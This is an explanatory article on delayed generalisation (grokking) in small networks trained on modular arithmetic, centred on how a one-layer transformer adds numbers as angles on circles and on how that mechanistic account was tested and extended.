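# Can small tasks explain delayed generalisation in neural networks?

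## Delayed generalisation, and why it is studied on small tasks

In delayed generalisation, or grokking, some neural networks fit their training examples early but do no better than chance on new ones for a long time. Much later, with no change in their data or settings, they become accurate on those too. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), mostly at OpenAI, described the pattern in small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. The word comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used it for a very thorough understanding. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team found the effect by accident when one member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. Some accounts date the discovery to 2021 because Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) presented a version of the work at a workshop that year.

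### The 2022 experiments

Each puzzle was a table in which each cell held the result of combining its row's input with its column's. The researchers trained a network on a random share of the cells and tested it on the rest, which they compared to filling in a Sudoku. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of rearrangements of five objects (the group S5). The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so it could learn a symbol's properties only from the equations containing that symbol.

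The best-known result comes from division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the network's weights. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely moved until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near 1,000,000. Between about steps 100 and 100,000, the error on that half rose. Engineers commonly stop training when this happens, which here would have meant stopping long before accuracy on that half improved. The team chose settings that made the delay stand out. This run had ten times the usual limit on steps and no weight decay, a training rule explained below.

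The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. For S5, when the training data made up 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, while the time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger shares of the table, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. On some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise within the budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

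*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines the delay as the time the network takes to master the test data divided by the time it takes to master the training data. This ratio is around 1,000 for the division run.

### Modular addition, and a network that can do it

Most of the later work uses a single operation, modular addition, which means adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Many studies use p = 113, where 100 + 50 gives 37 because 150 − 113 = 37.

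Division modulo 97, the task behind the famous curve, is closely related to modular addition. Every non-zero remainder modulo a prime is a power of a single number, and dividing two powers means subtracting their exponents. Leaving zero aside, division modulo 97 is therefore subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, and the two tasks are equivalent for a network that receives only arbitrary symbols. As expected, Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data.

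Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set up the version of the task that much of the field has since copied. They took all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and trained the network on 30% of them. The remaining pairs formed the test set, used only to check whether the network had learned the general rule.

For each pair the network produces 113 scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Accuracy counts how often that answer is right. Training works on a finer quantity, the loss, which first converts the logits $z_c$ into probabilities and then penalises a low probability on the correct answer $c^*$:

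$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{c^*}}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7. The loss never reaches zero, because the network can always put a little more probability on the right answer. This matters for grokking because a network with 100% training accuracy can still lower its loss, so training continues to change its weights.

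Weight decay also keeps the weights changing, because it shrinks each one slightly at every step, whatever the data. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, the shrinkage is 0.1% per step, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss would lose almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps. Over a long run, this favours solutions that reach a low loss with small weights.

Their network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only one attention layer and one MLP layer. Its input is three symbols, "a", "b" and "=".

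1. A table of weights, the embedding, turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second list that marks the symbol's position.
2. The attention layer brings information from "a" and "b" to the position of "=". It has four parts called heads, and each head decides how much to take from each position.
3. The MLP layer computes 512 weighted sums of the result, one per neuron, and replaces every negative sum with zero. This replacement is the ReLU function.
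4. A last set of weighted sums turns the outcome into the 113 logits.

In symbols, leaving out the constant offsets in the MLP layer, with $x_i$ for the list at position $i$ and $A^j_i$ for the share that head $j$ takes from that position:

$$h = x_{=} + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_i A^j_i\, W^j_O W^j_V\, x_i, \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\big(h + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}h)\big)$$

Everything in this network is a weighted sum except the attention shares $A$ and the ReLU. If the network combines a and b in any way more complicated than adding separate contributions, it has to do so in one of those two places, which narrows the search for anyone studying how it works. At the sizes above, the network has a little over 200,000 weights and 3,830 training examples, so it has ample capacity to memorise the examples.

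### Why two terms

With two terms (the numbers being added) and p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a researcher can run all of them. Test accuracy can therefore be measured exactly over every unseen pair, whereas for most models it is estimated from a sample. The network's entire behaviour fits in a table of 12,769 rows and 113 columns, about 1.4 million logits, and any proposed explanation has to reproduce that table. A third term would raise the number of inputs to about 1.4 million. Nobody can list all the possible inputs to a language model.

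Knowing the rule also helps researchers. They can tell whether an answer is correct or just a lucky guess, and work out a possible sensible procedure for modular addition on paper before searching the weights for it.

The experiments also take little computing time. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training records, includes a repeat of the p = 113 experiment. Training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136 (an epoch is one pass through the training set, and here also one step). Test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017, after about 74 times as many epochs. The full 40,000 epochs took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor, so researchers can train hundreds of networks. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand on a related toy task to map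 which settings produce a delay, and they call modular addition the fruit fly of grokking. More recently, *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) proposes studying delayed generalisation in transformers small enough that every possible input can be listed.

These small networks show delayed generalisation only in a narrow range of settings, which limits the general lessons that can be drawn from them. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, networks that trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs showed the delay. With 60% or more they generalised straight away, and with 10 or 20% they had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Pearce and colleagues report that the effect disappears if the model size, the weight decay or the amount of data is not right. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a network with 12,000 weights over many random starts, makes the same point.

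### What the small networks would have to show

The general lesson rests on a chain of five claims:

1. Researchers can reverse-engineer the finished network, meaning that they can recover from its weights the procedure by which it computes its answers.
2. The account they recover is correct and complete.
3. The account yields quantities that they can follow through training.
4. Those quantities explain why generalisation comes late.
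5. The explanation also holds for larger models.

Any of these can fail while the ones before it stand, and they call for different evidence.

Reverse-engineering succeeds when someone can write down the network's procedure and identify the weights that carry out each step. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and could trace the number line winding around a circle. The plot was suggestive, but it fell short of reverse-engineering because they did not say how the network used the circle. Nanda and colleagues did propose a procedure, in which the network adds numbers by adding angles.

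One can test such an account by replacing part of the network with the formula that supposedly describes it and running all 12,769 inputs again. If the account is correct, the answers should stay the same, and accuracy should fall sharply when one removes a part that the account treats as essential. Showing that the account is complete is harder, because a formula can reproduce every answer and still leave some of the network's internal work unexplained. In a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), the first write-up of this research, Nanda said that even this small model had details the team did not fully understand.

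The quantities in the third claim are called progress measures. Nanda and colleagues want them to change more smoothly than test accuracy, to change before it does, and to have a causal link to its later jump. Many quantities drift during a long training run, so the causal link is the main way to tell progress measures from the rest.

People often conflate the fourth claim with the first and third. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda described working hard to understand the network at the end of training, after which "what happened during training just fell out". That fairly describes how the progress measures came about, but it is much less convincing as an account of the timing. The networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, and those trained on 30% took thousands of epochs, but both ended up with the same kind of algorithm. Even an exact description of the finished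 network therefore fits both cases and cannot explain why one was late.

Tracking the solution as it grows does not explain its timing either. Nanda and colleagues ran their main experiment five times with different random seeds. Every run had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, yet the general solution formed and took over at different times. A progress measure can show this happening in each run, but not why the timing differs. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the change will come.

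To explain the timing, a theory would have to predict the length of the delay from things that can be known or measured before the jump, or identify a cause whose removal eliminates the delay. Two papers each try one of these approaches. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives a formula relating the delay to the logarithm of a ratio between weight sizes. The relationship held for modular addition and for modular multiplication, where all 20 runs showed a delay. On a third task, sparse parity, training and test accuracy rose together, so there was no delay to predict. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) changes the architecture. It limits how large the network's internal values can grow and how freely attention can depend on the input, and the delay shrinks dramatically or disappears. This is causal evidence, but the restrictions also suit the symmetries of modular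 addition, so the modified network starts out closer to the answer than an ordinary network does.

A resemblance between the training curves of a small network and a larger model would be weak evidence that the same explanation applies to both. Stronger evidence would be a correct prediction, based on a mechanism or measure from the small networks, about a model whose solution nobody knew beforehand. Specialists disagree about the prospects. Eric Michaud of MIT told Quanta Magazine that grokking is a good "model organism" for many aspects of deep learning, while Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" of what networks do today. Nanda, commenting on his work with Lieberum, takes a view closer to Belkin's. He considers the techniques very specific to modular addition and thinks people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer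 language model would be. Nanda and colleagues had left open a more modest approach, in which researchers use many small, well-understood networks to look for progress measures that do not depend on the task, then try those measures on models that nobody can reverse-engineer.

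## How a trained network adds two numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113 and concluded that it represents numbers as angles. It adds a and b by adding their angles, and the answer whose angle matches the sum gets the highest logit. They called this procedure Fourier multiplication. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the name to the use of sines and cosines at several frequencies, which is typical of Fourier analysis, and to the formulas for adding angles, which multiply sines and cosines together. Zhong, Liu and colleagues renamed it the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and that name is now common.

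### From numbers to angles

On a clock face, each hour is 30° further round than the last. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so you can add hours by turning the hand, without having to subtract 12. On a face with 113 numbers, turning the hand would add modulo 113 in the same way, in steps of about 3.2°.

The network uses several such faces at once, each with a different step. At frequency k, the step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn, so the number n sits at the angle $w_k n$, where

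$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and 2π stands for a full turn. Because k is a whole number, 113 steps always make exactly k full turns, and n and n + 113 land on the same point. With k = 1 the numbers follow one another around the circle in order. With k = 14 each step covers 44.6°, which puts 0 and 1 far apart and 0 and 8 close together. There are 56 different circles in all, since 113 − k only gives the mirror image of k. This network relies on five of them, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

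The procedure has four steps.

1. The embedding turns a and b into their coordinates on each circle, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a, and the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these coordinates and combine the products into the coordinates of the summed angle. If $\theta$ is the angle of a and $\varphi$ the angle of b, their sum $\theta+\varphi$ is the angle $w_k(a+b)$, and its coordinates are

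$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The same weights add up the results for the key frequencies, each with its own strength $\alpha_k$:

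$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens on every circle when c is the remainder of a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

Step 3 is a weighted sum, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers for a given answer c, and the network can store them as weights. But step 2 multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and only the attention shares and the ReLU can do that.

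The attention layer does part of it. Nanda and colleagues found that the "=" position pays almost no attention to itself (0.1 to 0.4%), so each head divides its attention between a and b. In all four heads the share that goes to a is close to

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + f(a) - f(b)$$

where f is a wave at a single frequency. This formula accounts for 98 to 99% of the variation in the shares. If v(n) stands for what the head reads from the number n, the head's output is

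$$A\,v(a) + (1-A)\,v(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(a)+v(b)\big] + \big[f(a)-f(b)\big]\big[v(a)-v(b)\big]$$

Multiplying out the last pair of brackets gives the terms f(a)v(b) and f(b)v(a), along with some unwanted terms that involve only one of the two numbers. Since v is also made of waves, f(a)v(b) and f(b)v(a) are products of a wave in a and a wave in b, as step 2 requires.

Two of the heads work like this, one at k = 35 and the other at k = 52. The other two both have attention patterns at k = 42, but with opposite signs, and they read almost the same thing from each number. When the network adds their outputs, the products cancel, leaving a stronger copy of all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay causes this arrangement, because it keeps the embedding small and the signal then needs amplifying. Since the heads supply products only for k = 35 and 52, those for k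 = 14, 41 and 42 must come from the ReLU neurons. The 2023 account does not derive how the neurons produce them. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise note that earlier work had found neurons with a single frequency each but had not fully explained how they combine into a solution.

### Working out 50 + 80

Take a = 50 and b = 80. Their sum is 130, and the remainder after dividing by 113 is 17.

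On the circle with k = 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. Their angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° past a full turn, and 17 is at that same angle. But 25 is only 3.2° away, at 35.0°, because it is eight steps of 44.6° from 17, which is nearly a full turn. On this circle alone, 17 scores 1 and 25 scores 0.998.

The other circles separate them. The table gives each answer's score on all five circles, with every frequency weighted equally.

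| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

At k = 35, the number 25 lies almost directly opposite the correct angle, which nearly cancels its high score from k = 14. Its total is about 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer, 17. The number 18 scores −1.97, so being numerically close to the right answer brings no advantage. The highest-scoring of the 112 wrong answers are 33 and 1, sixteen steps either side of 17, with 2.59 each. Physicists call this constructive interference, where waves of different lengths all peak together at one place and partly cancel elsewhere. The scores depend only on a + b − c, so the right answer leads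 by the same 2.41 for every pair of inputs.

One circle would be enough to get every answer right, since 1 is still more than 0.998. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this with modulus 67. They gave a network the coordinates of each number on a single circle, and it reached perfect accuracy with five ReLU neurons.

With a single circle, the right answer leads its nearest competitor by only 0.0015, so the two get almost equal probabilities and the loss is high. To match the lead of 2.41 from five frequencies, a single wave would have to be about 1,560 times as tall. That would take larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason their full network, trained without a head start, settled on four frequencies (4, 5, 7 and 26). Choosing a different single frequency would not help. Because 113 is prime, every circle holds the same 113 evenly spaced points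 in a different order, so some wrong answer is always right next to the correct one.

At the other extreme, a network could use all 56 frequencies equally. The right answer would then score 56 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5. Some networks do something close to this. When He and colleagues trained a two-layer network on every pair with p = 23, its neurons together covered all 11 available frequencies. The algorithm therefore doesn't require a network to rely on a handful of key frequencies, as networks like Nanda's do. The real p = 113 network also weights its five frequencies unequally, with signals for k = 42 and 52 about one and a half times as strong as the others.

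### Waves in the weights

This procedure would work, and Nanda and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence that their network actually uses it. Each kind rules out different alternatives.

They first looked for waves in the embedding, which has 128 lists of 113 numbers, one for each coordinate. Any such list can be written as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies, and a Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the list contains. A list without any pattern would contain some of every wave, but only six frequencies had a noticeable presence in the embedding. Five of the six also appeared in later parts of the network. A Fourier transform over both inputs splits the logits into 12,769 components, of which only 20 were significant, all of them products of sines and cosines at those five frequencies.

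This makes it very unlikely that the finished network is still mainly a lookup table. A table of memorised answers would not need to contain smooth waves, especially when the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols.

But the circles in the embeddings alone do not show how the network uses them. Zhong and colleagues found equally clear circles in networks that follow a different procedure, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

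### Reading the sum from the output

A more direct test is to examine the MLP layer's output. The network also has a bypass that carries the attention layer's result straight to the output, so Nanda and colleagues first tried setting it to zero. Accuracy did not change, and the loss stayed tiny, rising from 0.00000024 to 0.00000091. They could therefore treat the logits as weighted sums of the 512 neurons' activations alone.

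The weights in those sums form a table with 113 rows, one for each answer, and 512 columns, one for each neuron. If the network uses the clock algorithm, ten patterns should be enough to reconstruct the table, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. They reconstruct it with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Each pattern also picks out one mixture of neurons, or output direction, and the algorithm determines what that direction should carry. For instance, the direction that feeds $\cos(w_{14}c)$ should carry $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$.

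The researchers measured that direction over all inputs. Its two largest terms were the product of the two cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product of the two sines, with a coefficient of −43.6. These nearly meet the requirement of the identity in step 2 that the coefficients be equal in size and opposite in sign. The researchers then replaced each direction's signal with a single multiple of the predicted cosine or sine and calculated the share of the variance this explained. The share is 100% if the formula matches the signal exactly and 0% if it does no better than using the signal's average. Across the ten directions, it ranged from 93.2% to 98.2%.

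They also fitted the formula from step 4 to all of the roughly 1.4 million logits. With only five adjustable numbers, it explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's lowered the loss to 0.000000047.

These results show that the layer's output contains the angle of a + b, and that the output weights compare it with the angle of c. They do not fit an account in which the network uses its circles for something other than the sum.

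A high explained variance does not by itself show which algorithm a network uses, because competing formulas can overlap. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits that followed either the clock or the pizza algorithm exactly, then fitted each set with the other algorithm's waves. Both fits explained 81% of the variance, so a result of around 80% would be weak evidence for either algorithm. The 95% for Nanda's network is clearly better, but it leaves 5% of the variance unexplained. All of these measurements concern the output of the MLP layer, so they cannot show how the neurons compute it.

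### One frequency per neuron

Nanda and colleagues therefore looked at the neurons individually. They fitted each neuron's activity with a formula made of sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, and products of two of these terms. Such a formula explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). They then grouped these neurons by frequency. Within each group, the weights leading to the logits contained only the sine and cosine of that frequency. For example, the output weights of the 44 neurons in the k = 14 group have no notable component at any other frequency.

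The network seems to work like five small adding machines running side by side, each with its own neurons, and to add up their results at the end. For most neurons, this result rules out the alternative, in which every neuron mixes all the frequencies and the network separates them only at the end, but 79 neurons missed the 85% mark. The formula used to describe a neuron is also fairly flexible. It allows terms in a alone or b alone as well as the products that the algorithm needs, so a good fit shows that a neuron works at one frequency but not that it computes the angle of a + b.

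A network can fail this test completely and still be adding angles, if the researcher has listed the numbers in the wrong order. Earlier studies had reported that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer, with the same settings, to multiply non-zero numbers modulo 113. On the usual test, none of its 512 neurons passed the 85% mark. Every non-zero remainder modulo 113 is a power of 3, so Nguyen relisted the numbers by exponent. With this ordering, 496 neurons passed, and the embedding had only four key frequencies.

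This network had therefore learned addition modulo 112 with the numbers relabelled, just as division modulo 97 is relabelled subtraction. Nguyen saw the same mechanism from about 80% of random starts. Nguyen describes wave patterns but reports no ablations, so the evidence for the clock interpretation is weaker here than it is for addition. The result is still a reason for caution about negative results, because someone who finds no sparse frequencies may only have been looking for the wrong waves.

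### Removing parts of the network

The evidence so far comes only from observing the network, and a pattern can be clear without affecting the answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore also ran ablations, removing parts of the computation or replacing them with the formulas.

| Change to the network | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | +3% |
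| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' activity | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | −77% |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | −70% |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | −50% |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 | worse than guessing |

The most striking result is in the last row. Ten of a possible 512 directions carry practically all of the network's information about the sum, and without them its loss is higher than the 4.7 it would get by giving every answer equal probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it at all.

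Perhaps the oddest finding is that removing almost all of the logits' 12,769 components improves the loss by 70%. Those components must, on balance, have worked slightly against the correct answers. Nanda and colleagues interpret their contribution as noise and remnants of memorisation, which training clears away late in the process. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, because the loss was already so low that only the seventh decimal place changes. Accuracy was already perfect and stayed so. One wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would have pushed the average loss to at least 0.00008, hundreds of times higher than any figure in the table except the last.

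These results make it unlikely that the waves are a by-product of some other computation. If the network had a second way of computing the answers that did not use the key frequencies, it should have kept some of its accuracy without them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain that an ablation shows that a particular change alters a model's behaviour on the inputs tested, but not that the part in question is the only possible mechanism. The restriction to tested inputs is serious for language models but hardly matters in modular addition, where a researcher can test every input. The ablations still don't rule out other mechanisms, because most of them act on the neurons' output or on the logits, and two different ways of computing the angle of a + b would pass them equally well. Replacing the 433 neurons with formulas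 tests more of the internal computation, but the researchers fitted those formulas to the neurons' activity and did not derive them from the weights.

Sager and colleagues added a control that makes the frequency ablations more convincing. Removing a large part of any network is likely to damage it, so they compared the strongest frequencies with randomly chosen ones. Their network was a different type, with two layers of ReLU neurons and no attention, and it added modulo 31, which leaves 15 possible frequencies. The results are averages over five runs:

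| Six frequencies | Accuracy if only these remain | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 86% | 19% |
| Chosen at random | 40% | 62% |

The strongest frequencies matter far more than the others, although this network relies on a larger share of the frequencies than Nanda's does. Sager and colleagues also fitted the sum of cosines to the network's logits on the training pairs and used it to answer the test pairs, and every answer was correct. But the same kind of formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, so a formula can answer every test pair correctly and still miss much of what a network computes.

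### Other runs and other settings

All the figures for the p = 113 network come from a single training run, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the main tests on four more runs with different random starts. Each of these networks used three or four key frequencies, and no two used the same set. The predicted waves explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance along the networks' output directions. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it, as in the first run.

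They then varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers, and concluded that every network trained with weight decay that generalised used some variation of the algorithm. The formula for the logits fits some networks much less closely than others. Among the one-layer networks trained on 40 to 90% of the pairs, it usually explained 91 to 99% of the variance, but it explained only 64% for the network trained on 80% of the pairs. That network used just two key frequencies and still answered more than 99.95% of the test pairs correctly.

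The fit was also weaker in three networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, in this case a fifth of them at a time. These networks used eight or nine key frequencies, and the formula explained 71 to 74% of the variance. Their embeddings were not sparse, so the networks would have failed the first and simplest test. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation, but they did not test either explanation.

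## What the first explanation left out, and how completeness is tested

The clock account does not explain how the neurons of the MLP layer together produce the angle of a + b. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for a slightly simpler network in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle.

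### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Their networks are one-layer transformers with p = 59, in which every head's attention is fixed at half on a and half on b. With attention fixed, the ReLU is the only place where the network can do more than add separate contributions from a and b. The researchers trained on 80% of the pairs, and Nanda and colleagues saw no delay in generalisation at that share, so these results concern the algorithm the networks end up with, not when they learn it.

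Constant attention averages the two numbers' points on each circle, as in the pizza algorithm. Writing $w_k = 2\pi k/59$, $s = w_k(a+b)/2$ and $\delta = w_k(a-b)/2$, the coordinates of the average are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(w_k a)+\cos(w_k b)\big] = \cos\delta\,\cos s, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sin(w_k a)+\sin(w_k b)\big] = \cos\delta\,\sin s$$

The average therefore points in the direction s, which is half the angle of a + b. The network needs the whole angle to score the answers, so the MLP layer has to double it.

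The weights show how the network does the doubling it needs. Most neurons work at one frequency, which explains over 96% of the variance in what they receive and over 98% of the variance in their output weights. Each neuron also has an input phase $\phi_i$, which sets the direction it responds to most strongly, and an output phase, which sets the answers whose logits it raises most. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. For the neurons at k = 12, a straight line fits this relationship with R² above 0.99. A neuron that is most active when the average points in the direction $-\phi_i$ therefore raises the logits of answers near the angle $-2\phi_i$.

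Leaving aside the factor $|\cos\delta|$, which is the same for every neuron, neuron i adds the following to the logit of answer c, where $\Delta_i$ is its overall strength:

$$\Delta_i\;\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi_i)]\;\cos(w_k c+2\phi_i)$$

If the neurons are lined up by phase, each term is the area of a rectangle with width $\Delta_i$, and its height is the value of a curve at $\phi_i$. Adding up many narrow rectangles is a standard way to estimate the area under a curve, and this area has an exact value:

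$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\,\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the clock account's score for answer c, up to a constant. The derivation is short.

1. Substitute $\theta = s + \phi$. The second factor becomes $\cos(2\theta + w_k c - 2s)$, and since $2s = w_k(a+b)$, this is $\cos(2\theta - w_k(a+b-c))$.
2. Expand it into $\cos 2\theta\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + \sin 2\theta\,\sin(w_k(a+b-c))$. The sine part cancels over a full turn, because $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos\theta]$ is the same at θ and −θ while $\sin 2\theta$ changes sign.
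3. The ReLU leaves $\cos\theta$ between −π/2 and π/2 and zero elsewhere. The remaining area is $\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac{2}{3}$.

If $\cos\delta$ is negative, the average lies on the opposite side of the circle. Doubling the angle makes that extra half turn a full turn, so the result is the same.

The derivation also shows why the output phase has to be double the input phase. If the two were equal, the integral would come to $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos(w_k c - s)$, and the network would favour half the sum. The ReLU is also necessary, because it splits into a linear half and an absolute-value half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, and the linear half integrates to zero.

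Even five rectangles approximate the integral closely. For the input 0 + 0, where s = 0, five equally strong neurons with input phases 72° apart have ReLU outputs of 1, 0.309, 0, 0 and 0.309. The three active neurons add $\cos(w_k c)$, $0.309\cos(w_k c+144°)$ and $0.309\cos(w_k c+216°)$ to the logits, which sum to $0.5\cos(w_k c)$. Multiplying by the width of each rectangle, 2π/5, gives $0.628\cos(w_k c)$, about 6% short of the exact 0.667. The logit is highest at c = 0, which is the correct answer.

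In the trained network, the phases at k = 12 are on average 0.054 radians (about 3°) apart, which implies more than a hundred neurons around the circle. The gaps are uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.049, close to what random phases would give. The rectangles still approximate the integral to within 3 to 5% at each of the network's four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22).

### How general the integral is, and what it misses

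Yip and colleagues trained 150 more transformers from different random starts and repeated the analysis. Of the 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had mismatches in fewer than ten neurons. In 78 of the 100, the doubling of phases held with R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. So the pattern is common, but only about half of the networks showed it this cleanly.

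The integral also only partly explains the network the researchers studied most closely. With the factor $|\cos\delta|$ restored, it predicts logits of the form $|\cos\delta|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, as the pizza algorithm requires. This formula explained 86% of the variance in the actual logits. The clock formula, which lacks the factor, explained 98%, even though the network averages its inputs. When the researchers kept only the contribution of the ReLU's absolute-value half, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

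They traced the discrepancy to a weaker signal in the same neurons. In about 84% of neurons across the networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one. The linear half of the ReLU passes this signal on to the logits, where it adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

When a and b lie almost opposite each other on a circle, $|\cos\delta|$ is close to zero and the main signal nearly vanishes. For the same pairs, $-\cos(w_k(a-b))$ is close to 1, so the extra term favours the right answer where the main signal is too weak to do so. An analysis of only each neuron's dominant frequency would have missed this effect.

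The account covers networks with constant attention. In Nanda and colleagues' p = 113 network, the attention layer already does some of the multiplying, so the neurons receive a different mixture and the integral does not automatically apply.

### Proofs as a measure of completeness

The 2023 ablations did not expose the gap that the integral fills. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure of completeness in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask whether the explanation can be used to prove the network's accuracy with less computation than running it on every input.

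The proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy, along with a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy. Two extreme versions can be written without understanding the network. One always returns 0%, which is correct and takes almost no computation but is useless as a bound; researchers call such bounds vacuous. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Between these extremes, an explanation is judged by how much it shortens the proof (less computation) or tightens the bound (closer to the true accuracy).

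Gross and colleagues tried this on an easier task than modular addition. Their transformers read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They have one attention head and no MLP layer, and reverse-engineering them is fairly simple. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Three of them show the range:

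| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on a property of this architecture. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs that can be made from a sequence's numbers while keeping the largest and the last, it is also right on the sequence itself. The proof that needs the least computation uses more of the explanation, for instance that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number. Where the explanation leaves a value open, the proof has to assume the worst possible one. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from gaps in the explanation, not from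 mistakes by the network.

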